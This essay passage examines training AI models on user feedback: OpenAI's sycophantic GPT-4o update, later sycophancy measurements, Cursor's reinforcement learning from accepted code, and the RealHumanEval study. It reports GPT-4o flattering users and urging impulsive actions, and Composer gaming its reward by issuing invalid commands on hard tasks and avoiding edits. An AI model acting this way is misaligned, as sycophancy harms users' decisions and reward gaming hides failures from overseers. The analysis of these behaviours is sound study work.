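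OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company normally updates the model. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Teams test small changes separately and then merge them into one candidate. The sycophantic update merged changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (details kept from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

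Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

A small change in the reward weights can have this effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from user ratings gives them 0.2 and 1.0. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank reply scores 0.84 and the flattering one 0.68. At 40%, the frank reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.76. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the frank reply by about 5 at the 20% weight and divides them by about 2.2 at the 40% weight.

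Before the release, OpenAI's usual offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, those who got the new model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talk to each candidate model at length, and some thought this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it.

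OpenAI released an update despite a few testers' unfavourable impressions because it had good metrics and users in the trial had responded well. The company later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

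The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured no outcome independent of the training signal. It randomly assigned real users and recorded their thumbs up and down, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and their patterns of use. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs up and down, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter of its two accounts, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to let more users test models before release, and to let people choose among several personalities. In the longer account, OpenAI said that problems with hallucination, deception or personality could now block a release even when user trials looked good.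 It also added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an early testing phase for volunteers, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

The episode supports the prediction that training on users' approval can increase flattery, which Williams and colleagues had tested only with simulated users. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because several things changed at once and neither account reports the effect of removing each change separately. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. By OpenAI's account, the primary reward had been keeping sycophancy down, so the case isn't evidence that every reward makes a model sycophantic.

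### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI reported much less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. On an offline test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, according to the GPT-5 system card as quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

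Outside measurements also show less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, but a good deal remains. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that, in the ChatGPT interface, GPT-5 pushed back more and flattered less than GPT-4o. It still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and was more likely to show sycophancy than to push back. The study also repeated an earlier test of both models through OpenAI's API. Between mid-August and early October 2025, GPT-4o's results stayed about the same while GPT-5's reversed. The comparison used only 14 prompts, but it suggests that one measurement of a model may not hold for long.

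*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave people more supporting than opposing considerations, and that every model agreed with and flattered people on average. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but the increase could easily be due to chance. Chatbots based on GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2 were somewhat more sycophantic than most others.

These results can all be true because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. A model can stop praising bad ideas and still list mainly the arguments on the user's side. Giving in when challenged is a third behaviour, which *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) tested by disputing models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one question, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.97 for sycophancy, where 1 is the maximum, and the company's reasoning model o3 scored 0. That is a wide range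 within one company's products, although one question is little evidence about either model.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users protested, and retired it in February 2026 (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). The company later acknowledged that some people preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The protests show that users can feel strongly about qualities that have little to do with whether an answer is right. They aren't evidence that people missed the flattery, because the version users wanted back was not the withdrawn April update.

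### Cursor's accounts of training on accepted code

Success is easier to measure in code, because users usually delete suggestions that don't work. The maker of Cursor, a code editor, has published two accounts of training models on what its users do. Both are the company's own claims, without sample sizes or margins of error.

The first concerns Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

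0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best when it makes a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company released new versions to users several times a day because this kind of update needs data from the current model.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report for Cursor that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new model would make 79 in the same time, and users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. On these figures, the model learned mainly when to show nothing. That may well help a programmer concentrate, but Cursor reports no measurement of time saved or work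 finished.

In March 2026 the company described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. The company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version about every five hours, after running it through a set of tests. In a trial with users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster.

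Whether programmers keep an edit is a better measure of task success than whether they accept it, because it reflects what they thought after trying the code. The gains are small, though, and faster responses may explain part of them. Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay on Chai shortened conversations by 3%, even though the replies were unchanged.

Composer also learned ways to avoid low rewards. At first the company discarded any attempt with an invalid tool command, so Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it never wrote could not lower its reward. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until the company changed the reward. If a model attempts only easy edits, a larger share of them will survive, so the survival rate is informative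 only alongside the number of tasks attempted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks work less well in a live product than on a benchmark, because real users trying to get things done are less likely to accept them. This is plausible for code, since a program that fails is hard to overlook, but less so for advice. ChatGPT's trial users liked the April update, and someone who makes a bad decision on a chatbot's advice may not realize it for months, if ever.

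### Programmers' preferences and their productivity

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether preferences and benchmark scores predict how much a model helps. In the study, 243 people, mostly computer science students, solved programming tasks in an online editor for 35 minutes. Some had no AI help, and the others used models of differing strength through either automatic suggestions or a chat window. A task counted as complete only when the code passed hidden tests, so the outcome didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

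The table combines both forms of help, except where it names one. People without help took about 400 seconds per task.

| | Code Llama 7B | Code Llama 34B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time per task | +10 s | −64 s | −78 s |
| Suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat replies with code copied | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating out of 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

Code Llama 34B saved people almost as much time as GPT-3.5, but they accepted fewer suggestions from it than from the 7B model and rated it the least helpful of the three. Participants complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and in chat it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. These faults affected people's opinion of the model more than their results. Training on acceptance or ratings would have favoured the 7B model's behaviour over the 34B model's, even though the 34B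 model apparently saved people more than a minute per task.

The survival of accepted code was a better guide to time saved. Suggestions from Code Llama 34B and GPT-3.5 stayed in people's programs more often than those from the 7B model, and those two models also saved more time. This gives some independent support to Cursor's use of surviving edits as a measure, although Mozannar and colleagues followed the code for only a minute.

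Benchmark scores predicted users' speed better than preferences did, but a much higher score did not always bring a much higher speed. The chat version of Code Llama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version on HumanEval, and people using it finished tasks about 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than Code Llama 34B, but its users were only about 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o showed no clear further gain in speed, though it was added to the study later and without random assignment. The benefit also depended on the type of task. AI help cut the time for data manipulation by 26% and for editing existing code by 17%, but added 11% to the time for algorithm puzzles, which resemble the problems in HumanEval.

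No model significantly raised the number of tasks people completed. The researchers suspect that 35 minutes was too short for time savings to add up to an extra task. The study had only about 30 people per condition, so it could also have missed moderate effects. Even the time savings were statistically significant only for GPT-3.5. These models are weak by current standards, so the results are more useful for judging how far one measure can stand in for another than for estimating how much AI now helps programmers.

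The study offers indirect evidence about what assistant training adds. The automatic suggestions mostly came from models trained to continue text, while the chat window used the assistant versions of the same models. People rated the chat assistants significantly more helpful but performed about equally well with both. However, both the type of training and the way people used the model differed, so the study can't separate their effects. A chat window may feel more helpful simply because it answers questions.

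### A trial of task success

None of these trials compared whether people completed their own tasks using the same general assistant with and without preference training. Irvine and colleagues held the chatbot constant but measured return visits. Jiang and colleagues compared models before and after a training stage, but they studied a single purpose and used the measure they had trained for. Mozannar and colleagues measured completed work, but their models differed in much more than preference training.

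Such a trial would not need to be large. If half of users complete their task with one version and 55% with the other, about 1,600 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each of the versions in Han and colleagues' study answered at least a million prompts.

Measuring the outcome is harder, because a chatbot company seldom learns what happened after the user closed the window. It would have to follow up with users or start with tasks whose results it can check, such as writing code that must pass tests or handling a customer's complaint so that it stays resolved. Jiang and colleagues suggest using resolution rates in customer support and students' test scores as training rewards. Either could work equally well as the outcome of a trial, provided the developer had not already trained on it.
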